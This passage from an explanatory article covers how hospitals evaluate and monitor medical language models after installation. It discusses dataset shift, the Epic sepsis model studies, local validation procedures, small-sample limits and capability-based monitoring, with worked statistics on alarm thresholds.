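# Checking medical language models against local patients and changing practice

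## What can change after a medical language model is installed

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to search patients' records, write up visits, answer doctors' questions about treatment and draft replies to patients. Someone has usually tested the tool before a hospital starts using it, but often on other patients, at an earlier date and with an earlier version of the software. How far the result still holds depends on what has changed since the test.

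### What the models do, and how many hospitals use them

Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs a record-search tool called Scout. A doctor opens a patient's electronic health record (the software that holds notes, test results and orders), types a request such as "summarize this admission", and gets a written answer in which each claim links to the note or result behind it. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 requests from 2,635 users over eleven months. In an earlier randomized trial, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, with no loss of accuracy, completeness or relevance beyond the trial's allowed margin.

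The usual tool for writing notes is an ambient scribe, which captures the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can leave out a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. The same review cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) describes use by 1,295 clinicians in a European health system, though some of the research team work for the company that supplies the tool.

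Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Many US clinicians now get such advice by typing a question into OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical queries. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

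Clinicians have been slower to adopt tools that draft replies to patients' messages. The tool drafts a reply to a message sent through the hospital's website or app, and a clinician edits and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Reviewers in these studies often rated the drafts at least as highly as clinicians' own replies. In live pilots, however, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending. Most of the studies used simulated or de-identified messages, and many used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

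The best national figures on uptake come from an American Hospital Association survey that US hospitals answered between April and October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI, which creates new text, images or sound. Ambient scribes were the most common use, at 73%, while 42% of hospitals generated messages to patients and 34% generated discharge summaries. The survey also found that 54% used AI for decision support, but that figure includes older kinds of AI as well as LLMs.

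Growth has been fast, though the headline numbers slightly exaggerate it. The 2024 edition of the survey asked only about LLMs that work inside the electronic health record, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used them. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, not 77%. Both surveys are already dated because the market is changing quickly, but doctors' own accounts are more recent. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of respondents used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. By November, more than half of US physicians reported using AI every day in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

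### How an LLM differs from a predictive model

Hospitals used clinical AI long before LLMs, and most methods for checking it were developed for predictive models. A predictive model produces a single score for one fixed question. To build one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers take past patient records, label each by whether the patient later developed sepsis, and fit the model to distinguish the two groups. The model then estimates each new patient's probability of developing sepsis.

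In principle, a hospital can check a sepsis model's probabilities simply by waiting to see which patients develop sepsis. It can then measure whether the model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones (discrimination) and whether the probabilities match what happens (calibration). If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 will develop the condition. Calibration can worsen even when discrimination doesn't. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the true rates. As a result, a doctor who treated everyone above a fixed risk would have treated too many or too few people.

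Guan and colleagues reduce the check to an inequality. A model has degraded when

performance on recent patients < performance at the original test − an agreed margin.

Performance here is a single number, such as the share of correct predictions, and the hospital can compute it once it knows the outcomes.

An LLM doesn't give the hospital such a number. Its developers train it on general text and then to follow instructions, and the same model will summarize an admission, list past operations or draft a letter depending on what the user types. A hospital can test a sepsis model on one question, but the 80,465 requests to Scout contained 46,485 different instructions, most of which nobody had tested in advance.

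A model's answer is hard to grade even when it follows a single instruction. Two good summaries of the same admission can have almost no sentences in common. A summary can also be accurate in every line but omit an important allergy, and the only way to find the omission is to read the record. Readable text isn't necessarily accurate either. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an evaluation of AI-simplified discharge documents that patients could read more easily, but in which clinicians found factual errors, omissions and mistakes that might affect safety.

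In April 2026, clinicians at Duke were evaluating a discharge-summary task in Scout when they found that the model occasionally misread doses that doctors had written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake, by comparing the output with the chart. A sepsis model could hardly have made this kind of error. The reviewers caught it before the task went into clinical use, and Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose. Expert review is expensive, so some hospitals, including Duke, also use an automated judge, a second language model that grades the output of the first.

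### Kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it handles in use. In statistical notation, X is the model's input, such as a patient's age, blood results or notes, and Y is the right answer, such as whether the patient has the disease or which treatment is correct. Shift is a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of input and right answer occurs.

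The patients may differ from those in the training data. For example, a hospital might use a model built on elderly patients in a younger population. The mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X) does not, because a given set of findings still means the same thing. This is usually called covariate shift. The danger is that the model may have learned little about the kinds of patient who were rare in its training data.

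A disease can become more or less common after a model is installed. During an outbreak, a much larger share of a clinic's patients are infected, P(Y), but infected patients look much the same as before, P(X | Y). Guan and colleagues call this label shift. In their example, a sepsis model from Hospital A, where 10% of patients have sepsis, will tend to underestimate risk at Hospital B, where 20% do.

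Staff may record the same facts differently. In a heart clinic's notes, "MS" usually means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but in a neurologist's notes it means multiple sclerosis. Two hospitals could have identical patients with identical diseases and still give the model different text. LLMs are more exposed to this kind of shift than predictive models that use coded values, because hospitals' habits differ most in free text. The dose error at Duke arose from a way of writing that the model did not handle reliably.

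Lastly, the relation between the findings (X) and the correct action (Y) may change. This is called concept shift, a change in P(Y | X). Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors start treatment. A patient whose reading called for no drug last year may need one this year, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Concept shift also occurs between places at the same time. The best first antibiotic for a bladder infection depends on which drugs the local bacteria resist, so two towns can need different advice for the same symptoms. For decision support, this is probably the most serious of the four kinds of change, because the outdated answer is still fluent and well argued, and was once correct.

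All four changes can arise when a hospital adopts a tool from elsewhere, or over the years in a hospital that keeps the same tool. Guan and colleagues treat the two situations as mathematically equivalent because both require comparing two sets of data. In practice, though, a hospital knows when it has bought a new tool but may not notice that its patients have slowly changed.

### Patients, practice and the tool

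For anyone who has to check a tool, it helps to sort these changes by where they come from.

After a medical language model is installed, the patients can change in who they are and how often they have a given condition. Local practice can change too, including how staff write their notes, which guidelines they follow, and which drugs, tests and referrals they can offer. Patients and practice together determine a tool's local fit, which is how well it works for the patients, records, guidelines and resources where it is used. A tool may have poor local fit from its first day or lose good fit later. One way to lose it is through what Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness, when the model's advice goes out of date because it has not been updated as medicine changed.

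The tool itself can also change, for example when a supplier replaces the underlying model. The term "dataset shift" does not cover this, because the data may have stayed the same. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 85% of the hospitals with generative AI had at least some of it from outside companies and 61% from the maker of their electronic health record, while 29% had developed some themselves. One supplier's decision can therefore affect many wards. Epic sells the record system that 53% of the surveyed hospitals use, and *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported a new connection between that system and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare.

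Hospitals also change the tools themselves. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history with Scout and replaced it with a two-year window. Searches of the whole record had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. The change was sensible on cost, but the new window excludes an operation recorded only in a five-year-old note. A question about that operation may now get a different answer, even though the patients, doctors and language model are the same. Duke also changed Scout for every user when it added the correction for dose calculations to the tool's standing instructions.

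The remedy depends on what changed. If the patients have changed, the hospital may need a new alarm threshold or more staff to handle the alarms. If the tool's advice is outdated, it needs newer reference material, and if an update was faulty, the remedy is to return to the earlier version. To check the tool itself, a hospital can keep a set of last year's cases with their agreed answers and run them through the current version. A drop in the score suggests that the tool has changed, because the cases are the same. This test would miss a change in the patients or the guidelines, because last year's cases don't reflect either.

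### The same tool in two clinics

A change in disease frequency alone can make a sound tool look faulty. This could happen, for example, to a tool that flags urgent messages from patients. Interest in such tools is growing in US primary care, especially in clinics that serve people on low incomes. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, medical assistants or care coordinators in these clinics usually read messages before any doctor does, and these staff are often in short supply.

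Suppose the tool flags 80 of every 100 urgent messages (a sensitivity of 80%) and does not flag 90 of every 100 non-urgent messages (a specificity of 90%). Two clinics install it, and each receives 1,000 messages.

| | Clinic where 10% of messages are urgent | Clinic where 2% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 100 | 20 |
| Urgent messages with a flag | 80 | 16 |
| Other messages with a flag | 90 | 98 |
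| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |

The general formula, with p for the share of messages that are urgent, is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The tool catches the same proportion of urgent messages at both clinics and wrongly flags the same proportion of the rest. But the second clinic receives many more ordinary messages for each urgent one, so its staff open about six false flags for every correct one, while staff at the first clinic open roughly one. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop hurrying, and then even the correct flags lose some of their value.

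To match the first clinic's 47%, the second would need a tool with a specificity of about 98.2%, which means cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to under 2%. A supplier's claim of "47% of flags correct" is therefore of little use to the second clinic. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between clinics, but they can still change. If one clinic's patients describe chest pain in plain terms and another's mention it in passing, the tool may well catch a smaller share of the second group's emergencies, lowering its sensitivity. A clinic cannot calculate whether this has happened; somebody has to read a sample of messages, including those without a flag.

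### Three views on checking

Few people in the field dispute that hospitals should keep checking these tools after installing them. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and found that the reviews consistently recommended monitoring. However, the reviews showed little agreement on how to measure performance or how large a decline should prompt action, and they contained little evidence from systems in routine use. There are three main views on what the checking should consist of.

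Supporters of recurring local validation argue that every site should test a tool on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards, because results from elsewhere cannot show that it works for those patients. Supporters of capability-based monitoring respond that an LLM has too many uses to test each one, and that hospitals should track an ability such as summarizing across all the tasks that depend on it. A third group wants randomized trials, which assign patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the tool, because they believe accurate output matters only if care improves.

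## The case for testing at every site and repeating the test

The argument for recurring local validation comes from work on predictive models. Developers usually test such a model on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Sometimes they also test it on patients from another place or a later period, which statisticians call external validation. A model that does well in external validation is often called "validated", and hospitals tend to treat that as permission to use it.

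Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no model can ever be called validated, because patients and the measurements that go into a model differ between places and change over time. A good result from one hospital in one year doesn't show that the model will work at other hospitals or in later years.

The differences between patients can be very large. Researchers tested one model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. They estimated that a new site could see anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 actual deaths for each death the model predicted.

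A model can also depend on how a hospital takes its measurements, which is harder to notice. One program for finding hip fractures on X-rays had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers tested the program on fractured and unfractured hips from similar patients, X-rayed on the same kinds of scanner and with the same urgency, the AUC fell to 0.52. The program had apparently relied more on signs of the scanner and hospital routine than on the bones, and those signs would be of little use in a hospital with other scanners.

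A model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time. Surgeons in Britain and Ireland used a model called EuroSCORE to estimate the risk of death from heart surgery. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the real rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% when the real rate was 2.8%, although it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because if doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, the predicted deaths don't happen.

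Van Calster and colleagues conclude that good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result at the next one. They recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, go further. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models rely on information about how a hospital delivers care, so they arguably shouldn't work the same everywhere. They write that if a model of hospital readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. Clinicians also respond differently to the same output, which a dataset from elsewhere cannot capture.

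The proposed alternative comes from software engineering, where companies routinely monitor and retrain the models they use. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it on live cases without acting on the output, adjust it based on the results, and repeat the test periodically.

The two groups disagree about what external validation is for. Van Calster and colleagues want many more external validation studies, because only a comparison across sites shows how much performance varies. Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to stop treating external validation as the decisive test. The disagreement hardly matters to a hospital that can run its own study, since both groups advise doing so. It matters more to a hospital that can't, because it may have only results from similar places.

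### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case in this debate is the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive model, not an LLM. Epic built it from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

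In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They reviewed about 38,000 stays by nearly 28,000 adults in 2018 and 2019, excluding alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported an AUC of 0.63. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have had to examine eight such patients to find one case. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

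Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low alert threshold, and said that each health system has to set thresholds for its own staff. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183 patients but thought them few, since they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Epic's point about thresholds partly supports its critics, because a hospital has to test the model on its own patients to choose a threshold.

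The Michigan result is weaker evidence than it looks that models fail when they move to a new hospital, though people often cite it as proof. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a stricter definition, which may explain much of the gap. A later analysis of the same model, covering 77,000 adults at the same hospital, shows how much timing alone can matter. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture.

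Studies that apply one method at several hospitals give stronger evidence of differences between sites. In a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across separate external tests.

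Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but its AUC varied from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged encounters were false alarms. All four systems had already tuned the model, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still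 used the first.

### Testing an LLM that drafts discharge summaries

Youssef and colleagues wrote about predictive models. An LLM's output also depends on local notes, rules and language, although critics doubt that the argument carries over to LLMs because nobody trained them on any one hospital's population. In April 2025, the University Medical Centre in Groningen, in the Netherlands, carried out much of the local testing procedure on an Epic tool that drafts discharge summaries using OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

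The hospital first writes down the exact task and the version of the tool, including the model, its settings, its instructions and the kinds of notes it receives. In Groningen, researchers tested only the part of the summary that recounts the hospital stay, in Dutch. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise testing a locked version, because otherwise the result may describe a tool that has since changed. A hospital may not control all of this. In Groningen, Epic chose the model, and the researchers could not replace it or publish the exact instructions.

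The hospital next needs a sample of local records. McKinney and colleagues recommend consecutive cases, which include the ambiguous patients that people leave out when they pick examples by hand. The Groningen researchers took one week's discharges, but only 300 of the 1,065 patients had a finished letter from a doctor, and the researchers couldn't check whether the others differed. The hospital must also remove any existing summary from the notes so that the tool can't copy it.

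The hospital then runs the tool on live cases without showing clinicians its output, which is called silent testing. Doctors write their own letters as usual, and the hospital stores the tool's drafts for comparison. Unlike a test on old records, a silent test gives the tool only what is in the record at discharge, so a laboratory result that arrives later can't help it. Groningen used finished cases, so it did not reach this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced a collaboration called CANAIRI to promote local evaluation, and it is now developing guidance on silent trials. McCradden wants these trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

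Clinicians grade the drafts against written criteria. In Groningen, two clinicians read each pair of summaries, one from the tool and one from a doctor, without knowing which was which. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and noted whether they would trust the summary in routine care. They reported no invented facts, but they didn't have the patients' full records, so they could have missed a plausible invention. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used a more detailed form for 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. They checked each section of the summary and recorded inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up. Omissions also need their own line on the form. Twenty of Groningen's 292 drafts scored 2 or less for completeness,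 and half of those left out the clinical course, the main thing they were meant to describe.

An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so McKinney and colleagues also suggest running each case more than once. Groningen generated each summary only once, using the settings that allow the least variation.

The results should be broken down by department and by patient group, including age, sex and ethnicity, because an average can mislead badly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Most of the other patients had gone home from the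 emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis.

Before anyone sees the results, the hospital needs to set a pass mark and decide what it applies to. In Groningen, the median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the tool and the doctors. But the tool produced nine summaries (3.1%) that neither reviewer trusted, while the doctors produced none. At 1,065 discharges a week, that rate would mean about 33 such drafts a week before doctors' corrections. A sensible pass mark would therefore limit the share of bad drafts as well as set a minimum average score. If the tool fails, Youssef and colleagues would have the hospital adjust the model. With a supplier's LLM, a hospital may only be able to ask for new instructions, keep the tool out of some departments or decline to use it.

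Lastly, the hospital names the dates and events that will trigger a retest. Youssef and colleagues set no interval between tests, and there is little experience to base one on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Events are easier to specify. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) mentions new model versions and changes to the instructions or documents the tool uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds new guidelines, treatments and local ways of working.

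A retest is harder than the first test in one respect, because once doctors start from the tool's drafts, their finished letters are no longer an independent comparison. Graders have to check the unedited drafts against the records instead. Similarly, Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### Verdicts from small samples

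One hospital may not have enough cases to test a model reliably. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) set aside nine cases to test the final version of their tool at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals (*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*). The reviewing doctors refused to sign one of the nine summaries. That is 11%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of unacceptable summaries runs from 2% to 43%. A hospital that repeated such a small test every year would see improvements and declines that were due only to chance.

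Large health systems have the same difficulty when they divide up their cases. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham together had 19 sepsis cases in five and a half months under one definition, whereas Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200. Graders also add noise. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss hospital's study of LLM discharge notes, found low agreement between the physicians who graded them.

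Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable for adapting a model to a site, but it takes more data to judge whether the model is safe there. A better reply for LLMs is that a wrong sentence often reveals its cause, whereas a hospital learns almost nothing from a single wrong sepsis score, because good models are sometimes wrong. The reviewers at Duke didn't need a precise error rate to discover that Scout was adding up doses incorrectly, or to fix it.

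A small test is quite good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 5% of summaries, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects one summary in a thousand, the chance is only 6%. Hospitals that use the same version and the same grading form could pool their results to look for rarer faults, though they would first have to check that their results were similar enough to combine.

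### Local practice as the standard

A local test also needs a set of right answers, and the easiest to obtain is a record of what the local clinicians did. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with coughs and gives antibiotics to 60 of them, although only 10 of those 60 need the drugs. A tool that reproduces the clinic's habits will match its doctors' decisions in all 100 cases, while a tool that recommends antibiotics only for the 10 will match in 50 and look half as good. If the clinic repeats this test every year and adjusts the tool to match its doctors, the tool will keep recommending antibiotics for patients who don't need them.

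The first Epic model had this kind of fault. Singh criticized Epic for training it to predict only the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, even though clinicians are known to miss cases. Newer studies still have some of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so the study would have counted a correct warning about a case that was never treated as a false alarm.

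Supporters of local testing can reply that a hospital can test a model on its own patients without treating its own habits as the standard. Carenzo and colleagues designed their tool to follow national guidance on discharge summaries from the Royal College of Physicians and NHS England. In Groningen, the graders scored the doctors' letters on the same scale as the tool's, so doctors also lost marks for poor letters. A panel of experts could decide which of the patients with coughs needed antibiotics without seeing what the clinic had prescribed.

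The choice of standard can affect a test's result about as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues checked the same sepsis scores against three established definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is almost as wide as the one Wong and colleagues found between the best and worst of their four health systems. A hospital that chooses its definition after seeing the results can therefore largely determine how well the scores appear to perform.

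National guidance is also an imperfect standard, because local doctors are sometimes right to depart from it, for example when local bacteria are resistant to the recommended antibiotic. When a tool and the local doctors disagree, someone has to find out whether the doctors have a good reason or are only following habit. Graders who trained and work in the same hospital may not be able to tell, so at least one grader should come from elsewhere.

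## The case for monitoring abilities shared across tasks

Testing every task at every site gets harder as the number of tasks grows, and a general tool such as Scout, which Yeh and colleagues studied at Duke, has no fixed list of tasks to test. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals instead monitor an LLM's general abilities, such as summarizing or translating. They call this capability-based monitoring. They offer no data from a hospital that has used it.

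### Why patient drift may matter less for an LLM

The argument starts from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold for other patients. In Kellogg and colleagues' view, a predictive model is always overfit to some extent because it learns one task from a limited population. Its performance then falls as patients and outcomes come to differ from those in the training data. Because this fall is inevitable, it makes sense to monitor each model for it.

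An LLM is trained on an enormous and often undisclosed body of text, rather than for one clinical task in one hospital's population. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside that text, yet the model can still draft a visit note or translate a patient's instructions. Because there is no original population for the hospital's patients to drift away from, Kellogg and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't assume an LLM will get worse as patients change. They expect its performance to vary with context instead, such as how staff word their prompts or how current the model's medical knowledge is.

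This conclusion removes one reason to expect a decline, but it doesn't show that an LLM works equally well on new patients. A hospital can notice a shift without the training data by comparing this year's patients with the ones in its last test. If that test covered mostly short admissions and the hospital then opens a transplant unit, it can't rely on the old result for the new patients, whatever text the developers used for training.

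Some changes don't appear in the model's input. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with shifts in variables that a language model cannot capture from the text. Local antibiotic resistance would be a clinical example, since a patient's notes may not mention it.

### How the scheme works

Kellogg and colleagues group abilities into three families. Some tasks need several abilities; discharge instructions, for instance, call for both summarizing and simplifying.

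| Family | Abilities | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming content | Summarizing, extracting facts, classifying, simplifying, translating | Discharge summaries, visit notes, medical coding, patient instructions |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, finding documents | Decision support, insurance appeals, literature searches |
| Control | Checking facts and professional standards, refusing unsafe requests, monitoring tone | Automated judges, safety filters |

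The hospital tracks several measures for each ability. Some, such as the share of sampled outputs with factual errors, need human graders. Software can calculate others, including how much clinicians edit the drafts, how often they accept them and how long the model takes to respond. A sudden change in response time could be an early sign that the model has changed.

A measure may get worse because of intrinsic factors in the model, such as outdated knowledge, weak reasoning or sensitivity to the style of the notes. Extrinsic factors involving the people around the model, such as how closely clinicians check its output, may also be the cause. For an intrinsic fault, Kellogg and colleagues would usually try new instructions or better reference documents before changing the model. An extrinsic fault may call for a clearer screen layout or more staff training.

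Clinicians can't grade everything, so the monitoring has two tiers. Automated judges and simple measures screen outputs frequently, and people review the cases they flag. But judges don't flag errors they miss, and in a test by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, eight judge designs did little better than chance at detecting omissions. To catch missed errors, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged cases. Kellogg and colleagues themselves want people to recheck the judges periodically.

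The scheme also needs a central team, because staff who see only their own ward's summaries can't tell that other wards have the same problem. The team would keep a register of LLM uses labelled by ability, a record of errors and fixes, and example inputs from every workflow. Somebody must be responsible for finding the cause of a decline, and the hospital must decide who hears about a fault and when to take a tool offline. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that a central team will be less responsive to individual departments, and that staff may build private uses without reporting them. They expect the full scheme to be expensive, so for smaller hospitals they suggest a "lite" version that covers only summarizing and the main safety guardrails, with people reviewing simple samples by hand.

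### Three summarizing tasks with one fault

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hospital that uses one LLM for discharge summaries, visit notes and patients' discharge instructions. Each team occasionally finds missing information but sees no pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it discovers that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three tasks.

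They give no figures, but it is easy to add some. Suppose each task produces 400 summaries a month, and 1% of them normally omit something important. The hospital expects about 4 faulty summaries per task and 12 in total. Counts of rare events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, so if the hospital expects λ faults, the chance of seeing k or more is

P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

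If the omission rate doubles in all three tasks, each will have about 8 faults a month. A task whose rate had not changed would have 8 or more in about 5% of months, so no single team has much reason to worry. But the three tasks together will have about 24 faults instead of the expected 12, and chance alone would produce that many or more in only about 0.15% of months.

Pooling works much less well if the fault rate doubles in only one task. The hospital would then see about 16 faults in the pool instead of 12. A count that high happens by chance in about 16% of months, so the hospital could easily miss the problem.

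Comparing the two methods fairly requires deciding in advance what counts as an alarm. Suppose one hospital investigates when any single task reaches 9 faults in a month, and another when the total across all tasks reaches 19.

| Chance of an alarm in a given month | No change | Rate doubles in all three tasks | Rate doubles in one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any task reaches 9 faults | 6% | 79% | 43% |
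| Total reaches 19 faults | 4% | 87% | 26% |

Pooling still does better on the shared fault, with slightly fewer false alarms. But its lead is smaller than in the first comparison, because separate counts give the hospital three chances to notice the fault. Pooling becomes more attractive as the number of tasks grows. A hospital that watched 100 such tasks separately, with a limit of 9 faults each, would investigate about two false alarms every month.

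A pooled count can also rise when the fault rate for each task stays the same. Suppose 2% of discharge summaries and 0.5% of visit notes omit something important. A month with 400 discharge summaries and 800 visit notes would produce about 12 faults, while a month with 800 discharge summaries and 400 visit notes would produce about 18. The hospital should therefore work out the expected number of faults for each task, add those up, and compare the actual total with that sum.

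All these figures assume that graders find every omission. If they found only a quarter, a doubling in all three tasks would raise the pooled count from 3 to 6, and chance alone produces a count that high in about 8% of months. Kellogg and colleagues leave alarm thresholds and the frequency of checks to future work. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring methods should come with explicit guarantees about their error rates, which would include both false alarms and missed faults.

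### Whether dataset shift applies to LLMs

The idea that broad training protects a model against shift is older than today's medical LLMs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that broad training generally improves accuracy on unfamiliar data but may not help with changes over time or misleading patterns the model has learned. Later evidence fits that view fairly well.

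In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to turn intensive-care measurements into short written summaries, from which a conventional model predicted outcomes. They trained the conventional model on one dataset and tested it on patients from another hospital system. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.72, while models that used three older ways of preparing the same measurements scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The LLM-based method reached 0.89 when they trained the conventional model on the second system's own patients, so the summaries reduced the loss from moving between hospitals but didn't eliminate it.

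Fine-tuning an LLM, which means training it further for a particular task, can also bring back the older problem. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports on models that assign diagnosis codes. One fine-tuned LLM had an F1 score of 0.764 in live use at one hospital and 0.626 on records from a second hospital with a different style of documentation. F1 combines the share of correct codes that a model finds with the share of its codes that are right, and 1 is perfect. An older neural network fell much further, from 0.501 to 0.184. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a smaller loss, from 0.92 to 0.88, when an LLM fine-tuned in Bern was used on US discharge summaries.

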